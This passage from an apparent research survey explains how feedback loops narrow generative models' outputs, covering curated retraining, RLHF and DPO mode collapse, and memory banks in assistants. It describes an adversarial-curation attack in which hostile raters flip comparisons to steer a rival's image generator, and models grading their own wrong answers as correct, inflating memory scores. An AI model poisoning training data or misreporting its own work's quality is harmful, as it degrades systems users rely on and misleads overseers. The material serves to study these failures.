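Zhao and colleagues found that the same threshold also guarantees that the loop converges to one fixed point from any start, and that a small change in the reward moves that point only slightly. Without reference data, ideal selection preserves the shares of two styles forever if their rewards are exactly equal, but if one style's reward is even slightly higher, the other style eventually disappears.

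When Briesch and colleagues kept all the old data and added new data that was 10% fresh and 90% generated, variety still fell by 22% over 50 generations. It fell by about 11% with 25% fresh data, and by about 36% with 1% or none. The researchers expected every version to lose all its variety eventually. With 10% fresh data, some decline was inevitable because the share of real data in the growing dataset started at 100% and was still falling towards 10%. The formula above suggests that a steady supply of fresh data would eventually halt the fall, but 50 generations were too few to show it.

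### Experiments with small images

Ferbach and colleagues tested the loop on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, such as planes, cats and trucks. They trained an image generator on 50,000 of the photographs. In each round, the generator produced 50,000 new images, and a selection rule based on the K-choice formula kept 2,500 of them for retraining. A program that recognises the ten classes supplied the rewards in place of human users.

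When the reward was five times the program's estimated probability that an image showed a plane, almost all the generated images showed planes within ten rounds. The theorem predicts this, but the preference was extreme. A gap of 5 on the Bradley–Terry scale means a clear plane is picked over a clear frog more than 99% of the time.

Another run rewarded the program's confidence in its best guess, whatever the class. The class shares still became more uneven with every round, because the program was more confident about some classes than others. Those classes gained share just as city settings gained from a preference for drama. A company that filtered images for "clear" or "high-quality" examples could change what its model depicts in the same way.

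In the remaining run, Ferbach and colleagues kept the confidence reward but made two-thirds of the training data real photographs. The classes stayed close to even, while the average reward rose and then levelled off. If each kept image was picked from a set of 20, as the numbers 50,000 and 2,500 suggest, the bound on drift would have required more than 95% real data, so the loop was steadier than the theorem guaranteed.

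Falahati and colleagues repeated this set-up with groups that favoured different classes. They report the entropy of the class shares, which converts to an effective number of classes:

| Who did the picking | Effective number of classes, out of ten |
|---|---|
| One group | 1.0 |
| Two groups, 30% and 70% of picks | 1.0 |
| Two groups, 40% and 60% | 2.2 |
| Two equal groups | 3.0 |
| Five equal groups | 5.4 |

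Disagreement preserved variety, but it did little to help a group that made 30% of the picks. Under the theorem for very large choice sets, such a group would keep its favourite class if the two tastes were distinct enough. Small choice sets or errors in training could explain the loss. By the calculation above, a 30% group needs at least four candidates. Disagreement also preserved variety in a test with text. When two groups wanted answers of different lengths from the small language model GPT-2, the lengths stayed more varied the further apart the two targets were.

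### Hostile raters

Ratings may come from people who want the system to fail. Wei and Zhang (2025), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data*, imagined a company that pays people to pick bad outputs on a rival's platform. Let φ be the share of hostile raters, and let v be the weight that guides their picks, as w guides honest ones. With very large choice sets, their selection formula gives

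change in mean w = (1 − φ) × variance of w / mean of w + φ × covariance of w and v / mean of v.

The covariance is positive if hostile raters tend to favour what honest users like, and negative if they tend to favour what honest users dislike. Random clicks have a covariance of zero, so they slow the improvement without reversing it. The improvement reverses only if hostile raters consistently oppose honest users and there are enough of them to outweigh the honest picks.

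A small share of hostile raters can be enough to reverse a mild preference. In the story example with pairs, suppose hostile raters always choose the quiet story. If they make up more than one in eleven raters, quiet stories win most pairs that contain one story of each style, and repeated retraining moves the model towards the style that honest readers like less.

Wei and Zhang tried attacks on CIFAR-10 with a made-up ranking of the ten classes in which planes came top. With honest picks, the generator produced more and more planes. When the attacker reversed 20% of the comparisons, chosen by an algorithm to do the most damage, the generator ended up producing mostly the lowest-ranked classes. Reversing the same number at random did less harm. The results varied widely between runs, but planes and cars stayed fairly common in the run shown. On CIFAR-100, with its hundred classes, the targeted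 attack also lowered the average reward round after round.

Adding real photographs pulled the output back towards the photographs' even mix of classes, but not towards what honest users preferred. Such reference data dilutes honest and hostile picks alike, so it can protect variety without restoring the improvement that ratings were supposed to bring. The experiment also favoured the attacker, who had access to the rival's outputs, users with the same tastes, and a known rate of success.

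### Models that train on one another's outputs

With a single model and honest raters, more curation raises the average reward. *When and How Human Curation Backfires* (Zhang, Wei and Zhang, 2026) showed that it can fail to do so when two models also learn from each other. In one experiment, two generators were prompted to make images of CIFAR-10 classes. One generator's raters liked warm colours and the other's liked cool ones. Each round, a generator trained on 8,000 images, half of them real and half picked by raters. Some of the picks came from the other generator.

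The researchers then gave the warm generator 2,000 extra picked images per round, which raised the share of picked images from 50% to 60%. This increased the warm generator's reward when 30% or less of its generated data came from the cool generator. When the cool generator supplied much more, the extra images lowered the reward because many of them reflected the opposite taste and they reduced the share of real photographs.

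Zhang and colleagues describe a subtler way for this to happen. Even if the extra picks favour what a model's users want, they change that model's outputs, which change the other model, whose outputs then return as training data. This loop can reverse the effect of the picks. In the paper's smallest worked example, the feedback is so strong that repeated retraining would make the numbers grow without limit, so real models could not settle there. A simulation with 24 parameters per model is better evidence. Under strong coupling, more curation for one model lowered the other's reward, even though the direct effect of the picks was beneficial.

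AI systems that share data can also become more alike without any ratings. *Stability and Diversity of Networked Self-Consuming Generative Ecosystems* (Wei, Zhang and Zhang, 2026) models networks in which each system trains on its own real data and on the others' outputs. This exchange shrinks the differences between the systems. Whether the network settles depends on how much generated data each system uses and which systems learn from which.

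### How close are these systems to deployed ones?

All the experiments with picks used a computed reward in place of people. Real users are less consistent, and their preferences are usually much weaker than a 99% preference for planes. Weak preferences take many rounds to have much effect. A company that retrained twice a year would need eleven years to complete the 22 rounds in the story example. Cursor's coding model can update every five hours, so 22 rounds would take about five days, but Cursor uses rewards and doesn't simply retrain on chosen outputs.

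Most deployed models also learn from far more outside data. About 12% of the training images for the generator discussed earlier came from JourneyDB. If 12% of the training data were stories that readers picked from pairs and the rest were a fixed, even mix, dramatic stories would settle at 50.3%. This calculation assumes that the other 88% comes from outside the loop. Ferbach and colleagues point out that LAION-5B, a large collection of web images used for training, already contains generated pictures, so the share of reference data may be smaller than it looks.

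Prompts make the biggest difference. Ferbach and colleagues' generator received no requests, so a picked plane could take a frog's place in the training data. On Midjourney, a user who asks for a frog chooses among four frogs, so a general preference for planes doesn't affect the choice. Users' picks can affect only what the request leaves open, such as lighting, pose or drawing style. The experiment with warm and cool colours is closer to this, because the prompt fixed the class and the ratings changed only the colouring. A deployed image generator that learned from users' picks would probably still draw frogs when asked, but the frogs could grow more and more alike.

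## What happens when ratings are turned into a reward?

Curated retraining needs new picks from people in every round. A reward model removes that limit by predicting people's ratings. The language model can then write as many practice answers as its developers can score, and a single training run can change it as much as many rounds of picking would. How much variety remains depends largely on β, the strength of the KL penalty.

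### The best solution to the objective

The RLHF objective, average reward minus β × KL(π ‖ π_ref), has an exact solution. Both parts are averages over the model's outputs, so the objective is the average of

r(y) − β log(π(y) / π_ref(y)).

Now define a target distribution

π*(y) = π_ref(y) × e^(r(y)/β) / Z,

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving this for r(y) and substituting the result into the objective cancels the π_ref terms and leaves

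objective = β log Z − β KL(π ‖ π*).

Z doesn't depend on the model being trained. The KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are the same, so the objective is highest when π equals π*. RLHF is therefore an attempt to copy π*. Anyone who knows the reward, the starting distribution and β can calculate how varied a perfectly trained model would be.

In the story example, the starting mix is even and the reward gap is 0.2, so training multiplies the ratio of dramatic to quiet stories by e^(0.2/β). At a β of 0.1, the ratio becomes 7.4, and 88% of the stories are dramatic. At a β of 0.05, 98% are dramatic.

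Unlike retraining, RLHF with a fixed β has a stopping point, but that point moves if developers use the tuned model as the starting distribution for their next version. With the same reward and a β of 0.1 both times, 98% of the second version's stories would be dramatic.

*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that π* gives some probability to every answer the starting model could produce, and concludes that the penalty prevents mode collapse. This is true only in the sense that none of these answers becomes impossible. At a β of 0.01, about one story in 500 million would be quiet.

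### How a modest majority takes over

Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, express the same result in terms of votes. Suppose a share p of raters prefers output y to its only rival, y′. A fully trained reward model reproduces that share, so

p = e^(r(y)) / (e^(r(y)) + e^(r(y′))).

This makes e^(r(y)) proportional to p, and e^(r(y)/β) proportional to p^(1/β). The best solution is then

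π(y) ∝ π_ref(y) × p^(1/β).

According to Slocum and colleagues, developers usually set β between 0.01 and 0.1, which raises the raters' shares to somewhere between the 10th and the 100th power. If both outputs start out equally likely, the preferred one ends up with these shares:

| β | 51% of raters prefer it | 55% prefer it | 80% prefer it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51% | 55% | 80% |
| 0.1 | 60% | 88% | 99.9999% |
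| 0.05 | 69% | 98% | over 99.9999% |
| 0.01 | 98% | over 99.9999% | over 99.9999% |

The output matches the raters' preferences only when β is 1. The rule also applies to more than two options. In one of the paper's examples, 55% of people think the best way to reduce income inequality is a higher minimum wage, while 20%, 15% and 10% favour three other policies. If β is 0.1, a model that started with no preference among the four would recommend the minimum wage 99.996% of the time.

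In curated retraining, readers who always want quiet stories can keep those stories from disappearing if the choice sets are large enough. A reward model trained on pooled comparisons removes this protection because it combines all readers' preferences into one average before the language model begins training.

Amplifying the majority is sometimes useful. If 60% of raters pick the correct answer and the rest make a mistake, a β of 0.1 produces the correct answer 98% of the time, much like a majority vote. Slocum and colleagues point out that raters disagreed 37% of the time in one of their datasets, and that much of this was probably random error. In their tests, standard tuning did best on easy and medium maths problems. On hard ones, where the model had up to 128 attempts, a variant that preserved more variety did better. The formula treats mistakes and differences in taste the same way,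 so a setting that corrects mistakes also suppresses minority tastes.

### Why skipping the reward model doesn't help

Direct preference optimisation, or DPO, trains the language model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers without a separate reward model. It uses β log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) as the score of an answer and adjusts π until the gaps between scores fit the raters' choices under the Bradley–Terry formula. If a share p prefers y, the best fit satisfies

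β × (change in the log ratio of y to y′) = log(p / (1 − p)).

The ratio therefore changes by a factor of (p/(1 − p))^(1/β). With a 55% preference and a β of 0.1, the factor is again 7.4, and the dramatic share is again 88%.

Many datasets contain only one verdict for each pair. Taken alone, such a pair has a p of 1, which no finite gap can fit perfectly. The outcome then depends on how long training lasts and on how the model generalises from similar pairs with different verdicts.

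### Collapse as correct optimisation

It would be natural to treat a loss of variety as a failure of training that a better algorithm could fix. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, argue that it is often the correct solution to the problem that developers have set. They compare two answers under π*, where Z cancels out:

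log(π*(y₁)/π*(y₂)) = log(π_ref(y₁)/π_ref(y₂)) + (r(y₁) − r(y₂))/β.

If two answers start out equally likely, their final odds depend only on the reward gap divided by β, so a small β greatly magnifies the gap. At a β of 0.001, which GX-Chen and colleagues describe as common, a reward gap of 0.1 makes the higher-reward answer about 10^43 times as likely as the other. More computing power would only bring the model closer to that result.

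If two answers earn the same reward, the ratio of their probabilities never changes, as in curated retraining. A good answer that was rare therefore remains rare, whatever the value of β.

When the rarer style gets the higher reward, β determines which style is more common after tuning, and lowering β can increase variety before reducing it. Suppose only 20% of the assistant's stories were dramatic at the start. The two styles would be equally common at a β of about 0.145. At 0.1, 65% of the stories would be dramatic, which is still a more even mix than the original, but at 0.05 the share would be 93%.

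All this describes the end point of training, which real runs may not reach. GX-Chen and colleagues tuned a small chat model, Qwen3-1.7B, against a learned reward model and counted how many functionally different answers it gave. The average fell from 4.01 to 3.96 with one standard algorithm and to 3.88 with another, well within the margin of error. An embedding-based measure of diversity fell from 0.22 to 0.19, while word variety rose.

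In another of their experiments, the model lost more variety than the formula predicts. They trained it to answer 1 or 2 at random and gave both answers the full reward. The best solution keeps the model's starting ratio of 1s to 2s. Yet in all but one of the runs with an ordinary KL penalty, the model ended up giving only one answer. This was usually 1, which it had favoured from the start, but in some runs it was 2. Under the formula, equal rewards never reverse a model's initial preference, so the training process must have removed variety too.

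Chance is a plausible cause of the narrowing, because an answer that happens to come up more often in one batch gets reinforced more often and so comes up more often in the next. The forum post *Mode collapse in RL may be fueled by the update equation* also attributes it to the way training updates the model, and proposes a rule that gives each action only a finite amount of reinforcement.

Researchers also disagree about the role of the KL penalty. Slocum and colleagues attribute the loss of variety to it. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead attributes the loss to the goal of maximising average reward, and argues that the penalty opposes the collapse. The formula supports the second account in one respect, because without a penalty the best solution would contain only top-scoring answers. But Slocum and colleagues reasonably object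 that a single number, β, sets both how much training rewards variety and how tightly it holds the model to its original behaviour. It does both because minus the KL divergence equals the entropy of the model's output plus the average of log π_ref.

### Which cause is it?

Even a correct account of the objective doesn't show that the objective caused the narrowing in any given model. The preference data may be lopsided, for example because raters favour familiar text (typicality bias) or flattery (sycophancy). Supervised fine-tuning may also have narrowed the model before any ratings came in. In that stage, which usually precedes preference tuning, a model learns to imitate example answers. Experiments can separate these causes by changing one thing at a time:

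| Suspected cause | What to change | Result that would point to it |
|---|---|---|
| The objective | β, with the same data and reward | Outputs narrow further as β falls |
| The update process | The random seed, with equal rewards | Different runs settle on different answers |
| The preference data | The raters, or their verdicts | Outputs narrow towards something else, or stop narrowing |
| The supervised stage | The sources of the example answers | Outputs narrow before preference tuning starts |

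These causes can also combine. Lopsided data creates a reward gap, for instance, and a small β then magnifies it.

### Where the variety disappears

An early study, *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues, 2023), compared RLHF models with models that had gone through supervised fine-tuning alone. RLHF substantially reduced the variety of answers to the same prompt, but it reduced the variety between answers to different prompts on only some measures.

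The developers of Olmo 3 published the model after each training stage, so Karouzos and colleagues could examine the stages separately. They followed three training routes from the same untuned model, sampled 16 answers to each prompt, and measured variety as the average embedding distance between those answers. The table gives the changes in variety as percentages of the untuned model's variety, averaged over 15 tasks.

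| Route | Supervised stage | DPO | Reinforcement learning on checkable answers | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | skipped | skipped | −7 | 93% |

In the Think route, most of the loss of variety came before any preference tuning. The model had learned from about 2.3 million worked answers written by only two other models. The Instruct route started from that narrowed model and trained it on examples from a wider range of sources, which restored a median of 40% of the lost variety. DPO then removed much of the restored variety.

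DPO removed little variety in the Think route, but this doesn't show that DPO is harmless, because there was little variety left to remove. A cleaner test would apply the same preference data to two models that differed only in how varied their outputs were.

The study also provides little evidence about human ratings. Olmo's developers built many of the DPO pairs by pairing a stronger model's answer with a weaker model's, and used a GPT model to judge others. It does show that a model can lose most of its variety without any human ratings.

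On story prompts, the effective number of different stories among 16 fell from 6.9 to about 2.6, but a judge model rated the finished models' stories higher than the untuned model's in more than 97% of comparisons. The finished models are therefore better for someone who wants one good story, but not for someone who wants sixteen different ones.

Studies of other models disagree about which stage is responsible. Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde (2026), in *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction*, studied stories by 20 models and found that two characters picked at random from one model's ordinary output shared a name 7.3% of the time on average. They cite work by Hamilton and Mimno that traced the recurring pairing of the name Elias with a lighthouse to 3,053 stories in an open model's tuning data, which is unusually direct evidence for the data explanation. But they also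 cite a study by Liu in which supervised tuning preserved variety and DPO reduced it. After DPO, 40% to 79% of the questions in one test produced only one kind of answer. The result probably depends on how varied the supervised examples were.

### Changing the penalty and the raters

Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, tested the effect of β directly. They used 2,953 questions about everyday decisions, each with two reasonable answers that express opposite values, such as planning a trip in detail or leaving it open. They trained models to favour one side and tested them on 1,536 questions kept out of training. The RLHF runs used Llama-3.1 and simulated raters.

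When the simulated raters all agreed, the model favoured their side on 52% of the new questions at a β of 0.2, on 69% at 0.05, and on between 86% and 96% at 0.02 and below. The data and the reward models were the same throughout, so this is good evidence that a weaker penalty makes narrowing worse.

The researchers then made the raters disagree, by reversing some of the verdicts. At the weakest penalty, a β of 0.001, the results were:

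| Split among simulated raters | Questions on which the model favoured the majority's side |
|---|---|
| 100 to 0 | 92% |
| 75 to 25 | 93% |
| 55 to 45 | 70% |

A minority of a quarter made no difference. A near-even split seems to have preserved some variety, but the measure counts the questions on which one side's answer was more likely, not how often the model would give the other answer if asked again. The reward models trained on the 55–45 split scored the majority's side higher on only about two-thirds of the new questions, close to the 70% in the table. Their typical score gap was 0.01 or less. At a β of 0.001, even a gap of 0.01 allows a ratio of about 22,000 to one between the probabilities of the two answers. The language model could therefore have almost always given the same answer when asked the same question again, taking the majority's side on some questions and the minority's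 on others.

A 55–45 split should have produced a gap of 0.2. The reward models produced a smaller one, partly because they trained for only six or seven steps, which shows how far a real reward model can be from the ideal one in the proposition. The percentages are also somewhat unreliable, because each setting had only one training run per value and side, and the tuned models often put less than half of their probability on the two answer letters that the test compared.

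A narrow default matters less if users can still get other answers by asking, but Dierking and colleagues found that training can make a model less able to follow such requests. Llama-3.1 could take either side on request for 88% of the questions before supervised training towards one side, and for 0.9% afterwards. RLHF and DPO also reduced this ability. The loss was milder when the supervised model answered in its own words. When asked for the opposing view, it still scored 5.1 on a seven-point scale, where 4 is neutral and 7 is full agreement with the request.

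The supervised model also recovered the ability after further training in recognising which answer expresses which view. It could then take either side for 95% of the questions, while its default stayed on the trained side for 90%. A company could in principle keep a narrow default and still serve users who want something else. However, these models were trained on one side of one issue at a time, a much purer signal than commercial models receive.

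### Human preferences and checkable answers

Some rewards depend on correctness rather than taste. A program can check whether a maths answer is right or code passes its tests, and typically gives 1 for success and 0 for failure. According to the formula, training on such a reward removes wrong answers but leaves the mix of correct ones unchanged. If 80% of a model's correct solutions use algebra and 20% use geometry, the split stays at 80 to 20. If the reward instead came from a model trained on the choices of people who pick algebra over geometry 55% of the time, algebra's share would rise to 97% at a β of 0.1.

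The RL-Zero models, which trained only on rewards of this general kind, fit the prediction fairly well, since they kept 93% of their variety. How much they kept depended on the type of check, with 99% for models trained on following instructions and 88% for those trained on code. But the RL-Zero models had also learned less, solving between 50% and 61% of the problems on a test of school maths, compared with 93% for the finished Think model.

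Checkable rewards can still remove much of a model's variety. On the same maths test, the last stage of the Instruct route removed variety equal to 37% of the untuned model's. Olmo's developers used no KL penalty in this stage of the Think and Instruct routes. Without that penalty, a model gets the same reward whether it always uses one correct method or alternates between several. The objective therefore favours neither, and the result depends on the update process. The experiment with 1 and 2 shows how one-sided that result can be.

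Narrowing also reduces the benefit of trying a problem several times. When Karouzos and colleagues took the most common of 16 answers to each maths problem, the untuned model's accuracy rose by 24 percentage points. The finished Think model gained 0.4 points, because its answers to each problem were nearly always the same and usually already right.

### Do different companies' models become alike?

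The formula also shows how ratings could make different models more alike. Suppose one company's model starts with 50% dramatic stories and another's with 30%, and both companies tune on ratings from readers who prefer dramatic stories 55% of the time. At a β of 0.1, the shares become 88% and 76%. At 0.05, they become 98% and 96%, so the 20-point difference has shrunk to two points. Differences that don't affect the reward would remain.

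Jiang and colleagues found strong similarity between the answers of 25 models, which is consistent with this. But they compared finished models, so the similarity could also come from shared web data or training on one another's outputs. A model's outputs can also become less varied without becoming more like those of other models. Mozo Quesada and colleagues note that models have their own favourite names, such as Elara for Google's Gemma, although some names recur across many models.

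Researchers also disagree about how the answers are distributed. Jiang and colleagues reported that metaphors for time fell into two main groups, time as a river and time as a weaver. Schaeffer and colleagues labelled 2,150 answers, shared by Jiang and colleagues, from 43 open models. Rivers appeared in 90.2% of the answers and weaving in 3.3%, and weaving was not even the second most common comparison. Schaeffer and colleagues describe the pattern as one dominant idea with many rare alternatives. This affects the choice of remedy, because a different prompt can bring out an answer the model already gives occasionally, while an answer with almost no probability may require new training.

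RLHF with a moderate β would produce a dominant answer and a thin tail of others, but human habit could equally explain this pattern. Giving the same prompts to each company's model before tuning and after every stage would help distinguish the two explanations. If the untuned models differed and became similar only during preference tuning, the most likely cause would be shared tastes among raters. If the untuned models already gave the river as their main answer, the ratings would have contributed little to the similarity.

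## What happens when an assistant reuses stored examples and memories?

With a memory bank, ratings can change an assistant's answers without any retraining.

### The memory loop

An assistant with a memory bank first searches it for earlier requests that resemble the new one, usually by comparing embeddings. It copies the best matches into the prompt, along with the answers it gave at the time, and the model then answers the new request. A user, a program or another model scores the answer. The system stores the request, answer and score as a new episode, which it may retrieve for the next similar request. In *Memory Reward Inflation in Self-Improving LLM Agents*, Asadolahi, Amini and colleagues (2026) write these three parts of an episode as (q, a, Q). They point out that the score, Q, works as a reward even though nobody trains the model, because it affects what the system does next.

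The score can have an effect at three points. The system may store only answers that scored well. The search may rank examples higher if they have high scores. The prompt may also show the score beside each example, which can change how much the model relies on that example, even when the search doesn't use scores.

Ranking can create its own feedback loop. *MemX* (2026), a memory system for assistants, ranks memories by adding weighted values for similarity to the request (weight 0.45), recency (0.25), frequency and importance. Recency and frequency both depend on past retrievals, so retrieving a memory makes it more likely to be retrieved again. MemX uses a logarithm and a cap to keep popular memories from dominating. *Point-in-Time Financial RAG with Frozen LLMs and Market-Feedback Adaptive Retrieval* (2026) describes a similar risk in a system that reads financial news and credits a type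 of source whenever a prediction that cited it proves right. A type of source that does well early can be cited more often later, which gives it more chances to earn credit.

The retrieval rule determines how strongly ranking favours high scores. Asadolahi and colleagues analyse a rule in which the chance of retrieving a memory is proportional to e^(Q/T). T plays the same role as β in RLHF, and a smaller T favours high scores more strongly. Many systems take only the few highest-ranked memories, which is the limit as T approaches zero.

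The software company SAP runs a memory bank in which people's votes feed a trust score. Dhanyamraju and Raghav (2026), in *Shared Organizational Memory for Enterprise Coding Agents*, describe how coding assistants in selected SAP teams share lessons from earlier work, stored as questions with answers. Users and assistants can vote on each one. The votes enter the score through

B = (vR + mC) / (v + m),

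where v is the number of votes, R the share that are positive, C a starting estimate and m the weight of that estimate. If C were 0.5 and m were 10, one positive vote would raise B only to 0.55, while 100 votes with 90% approval would raise it to 0.86. The formula stops a few early votes from settling a memory's fate. The assistant receives the score along with the memory. By July 2026 the bank held 1,144 memories, but nobody had yet checked whether a high score predicts success at a coding task.

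### Similar requests, similar answers

This loop can narrow outputs only if models follow the examples they retrieve. Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025) tested this in *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* with three agents, which are language models that carry out tasks as well as converse. One wrote code to answer clinicians' questions about health records, one planned a car's path, and one identified attacks on a network of connected devices. Each started with 100 or 180 stored examples and worked through 1,200 to about 2,400 tasks, retrieving one to four past episodes for each one. Most of the experiments used the small model GPT-4o-mini.

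The researchers compared four rules for adding new episodes to the bank:

| What the system adds | Health records, correct | Driving, successful | Network attacks, correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 16.9% | 40.5% | 60.3% |
| Everything | 13.0% | 32.5% | 60.0% |
| What a language model approves | 31.4% | 37.0% | 60.7% |
| What agrees with the known answer | 38.9% | 50.9% | 63.3% |

Xiong and colleagues call the last rule human evaluation, but no people took part. The comparison with a known answer stands in for a rater who is always right.

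As the banks grew, the agents found closer matches for each new task, and their outputs came to resemble the retrieved outputs more. Xiong and colleagues call this experience-following. The correlation alone is weak evidence of copying, since similar requests often need similar answers. In a more convincing test, the researchers gave the driving agent the same retrieved examples but replaced each stored output with the correct one, and the agent did better almost at once. When the system stored every output, or every output a language model approved, the gap between the agent's results with the original and corrected outputs widened as the run went on. Old errors were causing new ones, which the system then stored. With the strict rule the gap closed, and after about 2,000 tasks the agent did slightly better with its own memories than with the corrected ones.

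The quality of the scores also mattered for deletion. One rule deleted memories that had been retrieved several times and had led to poor results on average. With accurate scores, it raised the network agent's accuracy from 63.3% to 67.7%. When a language model did the scoring, the same rule lowered accuracy from 60.7% to 53.1% by sometimes deleting good examples.

A model doesn't always use the memories it retrieves. *Enhancing LLMs through human feedback* (2026) tested a question-answering system that stored 210 comments from real customers. When given 80 reworded versions of the customers' original questions, the system found relevant feedback 95% of the time but used it in only 61% of its answers.

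Xiong and colleagues measured accuracy, mostly on tasks that need only one correct answer. The loss of variety should appear in open-ended requests, where a model that follows its memory leaves out other good answers.

### Stored preferences and open-ended questions

*MemBubble* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2026) measured that drawback with histories built from real conversations. The researchers searched two public collections of chats for preferences that users had clearly expressed, then wrote questions about the same kind of choice in a different setting. If a user liked Python for one kind of cloud program, the question might ask for a programming language for some other purpose, without mentioning Python. They mixed the original conversation with up to 50 unrelated ones to imitate a long history, and produced 1,000 histories with one question each.

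Six models answered every question ten times, with no memory, with the full history in the prompt, or with one of five memory systems. The simplest system, NaiveRAG, retrieves whole past conversations, while the others first process the history into stored memories. A judge model sorted the answers into functionally different kinds, and Tan and colleagues used these groupings to calculate distinct-k and entropy. The table shows average changes from the no-memory condition.

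| Added to the question | Distinct answers | Entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Full history | +1.8% | +2.4% |
| MemoryOS | −16.5% | −21.8% |
| NaiveRAG | −17.1% | −22.8% |
| MemoryBank | −28.6% | −39.6% |
| A-Mem | −28.7% | −39.9% |
| mem0 | −33.9% | −46.7% |

Across the five memory systems, the number of distinct answers fell by 25.0% and entropy by 34.1%. With memory, about 34% of the questions produced only one kind of answer in ten tries, compared with about 6% without it. OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol lost the most variety, going from 3.67 distinct answers without memory to 2.16 with mem0. Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash lost the least, but it gave only 2.30 distinct answers without memory.

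The full history contains the same preference but caused no loss of variety on average, though its effect differed between models. Entropy fell from 1.37 to 1.03 bits for Claude Haiku 4.5 and rose from 1.14 to 1.36 for GLM-5.3-flash. Still, access to a preference doesn't necessarily narrow a model's answers. A likely explanation is that memory systems pick the preference out of a long record and place it next to the question, where it is hard to ignore. Consistent with this, the conditions that lost more variety also recommended the user's preferred option more often. The explanation also fits what Tan and colleagues found when they varied the number of unrelated conversations in a subset of 200 histories: longer histories generally reduced the loss. With A-Mem, the model lost 1.39 distinct answers with no unrelated conversations and 0.54 with 100.

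Retrieving more memories helped only a little. Going from one memory to 20 cut NaiveRAG's loss from 1.27 to 0.88 distinct answers, but mem0's loss stayed at about 1.1 or 1.2.

Tan and colleagues also tried changes that a user could make:

- Rewording the question ten ways and asking each version once raised entropy in every condition, but the memory systems stayed below both the no-memory and full-history conditions.
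- An instruction to give diverse answers had little effect.
- Raising the temperature increased variety up to about 1.0 and added little beyond that, without closing the gap.
- More reasoning before each answer slightly reduced variety.

The size of the losses depends on how Tan and colleagues chose the questions. They kept only questions that drew varied answers in a trial without memory, and every question involved a kind of choice for which the user had a stored preference. Answers to ordinary requests would probably narrow less. The histories were also fixed, so the answers never entered the bank and the experiment measures only one pass through the loop. It didn't pool answers from different users, so it can't show whether their assistants also grew more alike.

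### Are the missing answers useful?

Someone who loves Python may be happy to get Python every time, so testing whether personalisation removes helpful answers requires knowing which answers suit each person. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models*, paired 50 user profiles with 100 requests for advice. They collected about 20 answers to each request and had a language model mark which would be useful to each user. Human checkers agreed with 84% of the markings they reviewed.

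Across 13 models, answers included an average of 81% of the useful options when the model had no information about the user. This fell to 43% with a user profile, 55% with retrieved past conversations and 40% with both. The omissions varied with user attributes such as age, gender and physical health. A regression in the same paper gives much smaller losses, 5.5 percentage points for a profile and 2.5 for retrieved conversations, so the direction of the effect is more certain than its size. The researchers also wrote the artificial past conversations to elicit personalised answers.

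Besides affecting variety, personal information made models more likely to mention irrelevant details about the user and to take the user's side. When the researchers reversed the preference in a profile, 94.8% of answers to opinion questions switched sides, so the models were following the content of the preference, not merely reacting to the presence of a profile.

The researchers then asked models to consider, before answering, whether the personal information was needed. This removed most of the irrelevant remarks but restored few of the missing options, so a user's preferences can still determine what a model recommends even when it doesn't mention them. With a profile and memories, Claude Haiku 4.5 went from 31% to 39% of the useful options, far below the 83% it reached without them.

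### Wrong answers with good scores

Memory can also preserve mistakes. Asadolahi and colleagues had models answer factual questions and grade their own answers without seeing the correct ones. Claude Haiku 4.5 approved 31% of its wrong answers, GPT-5.4 approved 41%, and GPT-5.4-mini approved 54%. The sets differed in how the correct answers were established, so these figures can't be used to rank the models, but they show that the problem occurs in models from more than one company and of different sizes.

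Inflation here means the stored score minus the score the answer deserves. Suppose a bank holds 90 right answers, which deserve a score of 1, and ten wrong ones, which deserve 0. It retrieves answers in proportion to e^(Q/T), where Q is the stored score and T is 0.5. With accurate scores, the wrong answers make up about 1.5% of retrievals. If all ten are scored 1 instead, their share rises to 10%. If the search ignores scores, inflation doesn't change which memories are retrieved, but a wrong example labelled "correct" can still mislead the model more than one labelled "wrong".

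Asadolahi and colleagues also worked out how such errors accumulate. Let p be the share of trusted memories that are wrong, and let the agent's error rate be e = e₀ + κp, where e₀ is the rate with a clean bank and κ measures how much bad memories hurt. If the grader approves wrong answers with probability l and right ones with probability s, the share of wrong answers among new trusted memories is

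p_new = e·l / (e·l + (1 − e)·s).

For an agent that writes database queries, the estimated values were e₀ = 0.32, κ = 0.38, l = 0.76 and s = 0.90. With these values, 28% of the first memories added to a clean bank would be wrong. Those memories would cause further errors, and the share of wrong memories would settle at 45%. In the real bank, it reached 42%. The estimates came from the same runs, so the close match shows only that the model is consistent with the data. Testing whether the model can forecast results would take new runs.

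### Why a second opinion may not help

To try to correct the inflated scores in the Claude Haiku 4.5 bank, Asadolahi and colleagues had other models check them. For each checker, they measured how well its scores tracked correctness and how closely its errors followed the inflation in the original scores.

| Checker | Correlation with correctness | Correlation of its errors with the inflation |
|---|---|---|
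| GPT-5.4-nano | −0.04 | 0.11 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.18 | 0.32 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.29 | 0.31 |
| Average of these three | 0.20 | 0.33 |
| Checker that looks up outside evidence | 0.76 | 0.05 |

The larger models tracked correctness better, but they tended to approve the same wrong answers Claude had approved. A panel of judges didn't solve this, because averaging removes only errors that differ between judges. When all three judges agreed, they were right 21% of the time. The checker that looked up evidence performed far better on both measures.

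A short calculation shows why shared errors matter. Suppose the system moves each stored score a fraction a of the way towards the checker's score. Write the checker's error as c times the original inflation b, plus an unrelated error u. The variance of the remaining inflation is then

(1 − a(1 − c))² Var(b) + a² Var(u).

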